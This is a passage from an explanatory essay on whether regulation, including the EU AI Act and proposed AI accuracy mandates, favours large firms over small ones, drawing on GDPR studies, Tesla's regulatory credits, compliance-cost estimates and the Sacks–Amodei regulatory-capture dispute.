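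*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

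Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. In a market split 40–30–30, this measure would rise by 17% if the leader's share grew to 54% and the other two fell to 23% each.

The two GDPR studies differ on how long the effects lasted. App entry stayed low for several quarters after the law took effect. But in a 2022 version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the overall changes among website suppliers had faded by the end of 2018 and persisted only in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. One possible reason is that a website can quickly restore a supplier it has dropped, while a developer who never launched an app has no earlier users to win back.

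The website study also points to an advantage for large suppliers that has little to do with fixed costs. A cautious customer may choose a large supplier because it seems less likely to break the law. If a hospital could be blamed for using an inaccurate diagnostic system, its managers might prefer a well-known vendor to a start-up with better test results.

### How vehicle rules paid Tesla

California's electric-car quotas let carmakers trade. A company that sold more zero-emission cars than it had to earned credits, which it could sell to companies that fell short. Other vehicle rules in the United States and Europe have allowed similar trades. Tesla sold only electric cars, so it earned credits at almost no extra cost. These figures are from its annual reports:

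| Year | Income from regulatory credits | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $194 million | Loss of $74 million |
| 2020 | $1.58 billion | Profit of $0.72 billion |
| 2024 | $2.76 billion | Profit of $7.1 billion |

Tesla would have lost money in 2020 without the credits, which brought in about $9.4 billion between 2020 and 2024. Tesla was no longer small by then, but earlier credit payments had helped it while it was losing money and its rivals were making millions of cars a year.

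The rule rewarded one company for a new design, but it also let carmakers that bought credits put off redesigning their own cars. The income from selling credits depended on the rule staying in force. Once Congress removed the fines for missing the federal fuel economy standard, American carmakers had much less reason to buy credits under it.

An AI law could in theory let companies trade accuracy credits. A developer whose tax software made half the permitted number of errors could sell credits to a developer whose software made too many. This would be harder to justify than trading credits for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whichever car emits it. A wrong tax refund and a missed cancer do very different harm, so regulators would probably have to limit trading to a single task. Even then, customers of the less accurate product would suffer its extra errors, while the other company's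 customers would get the benefit of fewer errors.

Rules can also help newcomers by creating customers for specialist suppliers, as the emission limits did for Engelhard, which made catalysts. The GDPR did the same for companies that sell privacy-compliance software, such as OneTrust, founded in 2016. Such suppliers can reduce fixed costs for small firms. If a checker for legal citations costs $2 million to develop and 100 small companies share the cost, each pays $20,000. A company with $10 million in revenue would then spend 0.2% of it on the checker, instead of the 20% needed to develop one alone.

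### What European companies may have to pay

Most estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost were made before legislators agreed on its text. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the requirements could add up to €29,277, or about 17%, to the cost of a high-risk system that took €170,000 to develop. The largest part, €10,733, was for accuracy and robustness. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

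The quality system is the clearest fixed cost, because a company needs one however few customers it has. At the top of the range, setting it up would cost 3.3% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €10 million and 0.0033% for one with revenue of €10 billion.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticizes technology regulation, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that this estimate applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although they expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. They added that the 17% was for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. A careful developer tests its product anyway, so the law would add less to its costs.

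Nobody can yet say what the accuracy requirement alone will cost, because the standard doesn't exist and companies will propose their own thresholds.

Small companies get some relief. Under the 2024 Act, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and whichever is higher for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a maximum of €300,000. Small companies may also submit simpler technical documents and get priority access to sandboxes, where they can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. The 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees that have outgrown the small-company category.

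These concessions reduce paperwork costs and fines, but they don't exempt small companies from the accuracy requirement. They would help much less under a strict accuracy threshold, because testing could become the main expense. The table shows the cost of error-free tests, again at five minutes per answer, with an expert who charges $100 an hour (an invented rate).

| Error limit | Cases needed | Cost of checking | Share of $10 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
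|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $2,500 | 0.025% | 0.000025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $250,000 | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $25 million | 250% | 0.25% |

A start-up could easily afford to prove that its system meets the loosest limit, but proving that it meets the strictest would cost more than two years' revenue, even if the system were perfect. The fixed-cost argument is therefore much stronger against strict accuracy mandates than against moderate ones.

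A regulator could remove most of small companies' disadvantage by running the accuracy test itself. NIST already runs such tests for facial recognition and doesn't charge the vendors. A small company then doesn't need its own test data or money for experts, though taxpayers pay instead.

### The "regulatory capture" dispute

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, has repeatedly accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of attempting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) started the latest exchange at the end of November 2026 by outlining possible legislation for the most advanced AI. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI,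 and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

These five safety proposals aim to prevent disasters such as a loss of human control. None would limit how often a chatbot may give a false answer, but Sacks's objection would apply to an accuracy mandate too.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. A large laboratory might need one risk assessment for a model it sells to everybody, while a small firm that builds a custom model for each of 40 clients might need 40 assessments.

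Amodei (2025) had already answered the general charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026 he said Anthropic tried to "disadvantage (slow down)" the leading developers while helping smaller competitors, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*.

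Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes such exemptions. Its rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. For a company just above the revenue threshold, an annual cost of $2 million would be about 0.4% of its AI revenue.

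If the November proposals kept those conditions, most of the small custom models that Sacks mentioned would be exempt, but exemptions can shrink over time. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He argued that its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold based only on calculations would cover more companies each year. Adding a revenue condition would protect small firms for longer, although a well-funded start-up could pass the $1 billion research threshold before it had many sales.

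Legislators can also change an exemption under pressure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to opponents' concerns. Lawfare describes a similar $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act, but notes that start-ups dispute Amodei's claims about protecting smaller companies.

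Amodei's reply is convincing about companies that stay well below the thresholds, but less so about those that hope to grow past them. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has no interest in limiting competition, but a rule's effect on small companies depends on its wording rather than its supporters' motives.

Exempting small companies would be harder under an accuracy mandate than under a safety law that targets dangers only the most powerful models pose. Such a safety law can leave out most small companies, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter. But a missed melanoma does the same harm whether the detector came from Google or from a company with five employees, so exempting small companies from an accuracy mandate would leave patients who rely on their products less protected.

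### Large models or narrow specialists?

Sacks's point about model families could be reversed for accuracy, because accuracy depends on the task. A company that sold a general model for 50 regulated uses might need 50 separate tests. At $250,000 each, the tests would cost $12.5 million, or 0.125% of $10 billion in revenue. A company of that size could afford this, but it would have no reason to pay $250,000 to test a use that brought in only $200,000. It might leave such markets to specialists, who know the field and need only one test.

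Medical AI provides some evidence that specialist companies can compete under numerical thresholds. Specialists developed IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, and its later rivals, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Google had published strong research results two years before the FDA cleared IDx-DR, so technical ability and money didn't decide which company got clearance first. All three specialists still had to pay for trials with hundreds of patients, and the record doesn't show how many others gave up because they couldn't afford one.

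Specialists have the clearest advantage when a computer can check the answers. For a tax calculation, an official program could check the answers to 3 million cases without experts, so testing against even the strictest limit in the table might be affordable. A small company could sell a calculator built on explicit rules. A large developer could attach a similar calculator to its chatbot, but it would also have to show that the chatbot entered the right figures.

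Many specialists, however, rent a model from a large developer and add documents, instructions or checks. If the developer updates the model every month and the law requires a new $250,000 test each time, a specialist with $10 million in annual revenue would spend $3 million a year, or 30% of its revenue, on tests. It could avoid retesting after every update by keeping an old version for as long as the developer offers it, or by switching to a model with published weights that it can run itself. Otherwise, an accuracy mandate would make it more dependent on the companies that the mandate's supporters hope it could challenge.

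Strict accuracy limits for answers to open-ended questions would favour the largest developers even more. No small company sells a checkable system that can answer questions on every subject, and the models that do best on difficult factual tests come from companies such as Google and Anthropic. If a legislature required the accuracy of the best current model, only one or two developers might be able to sell a general chatbot.

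In narrow markets, if only a specialist's hybrid system could meet the accuracy threshold, the specialist would be in a position like Tesla's. Large companies might then try to buy the technology, as GM did when it took control of a leading electric-car battery in the 1990s. A large AI developer that bought the specialist could sell the new design itself or keep it from rivals, so whether an accuracy rule helped newcomers would also depend on competition authorities.
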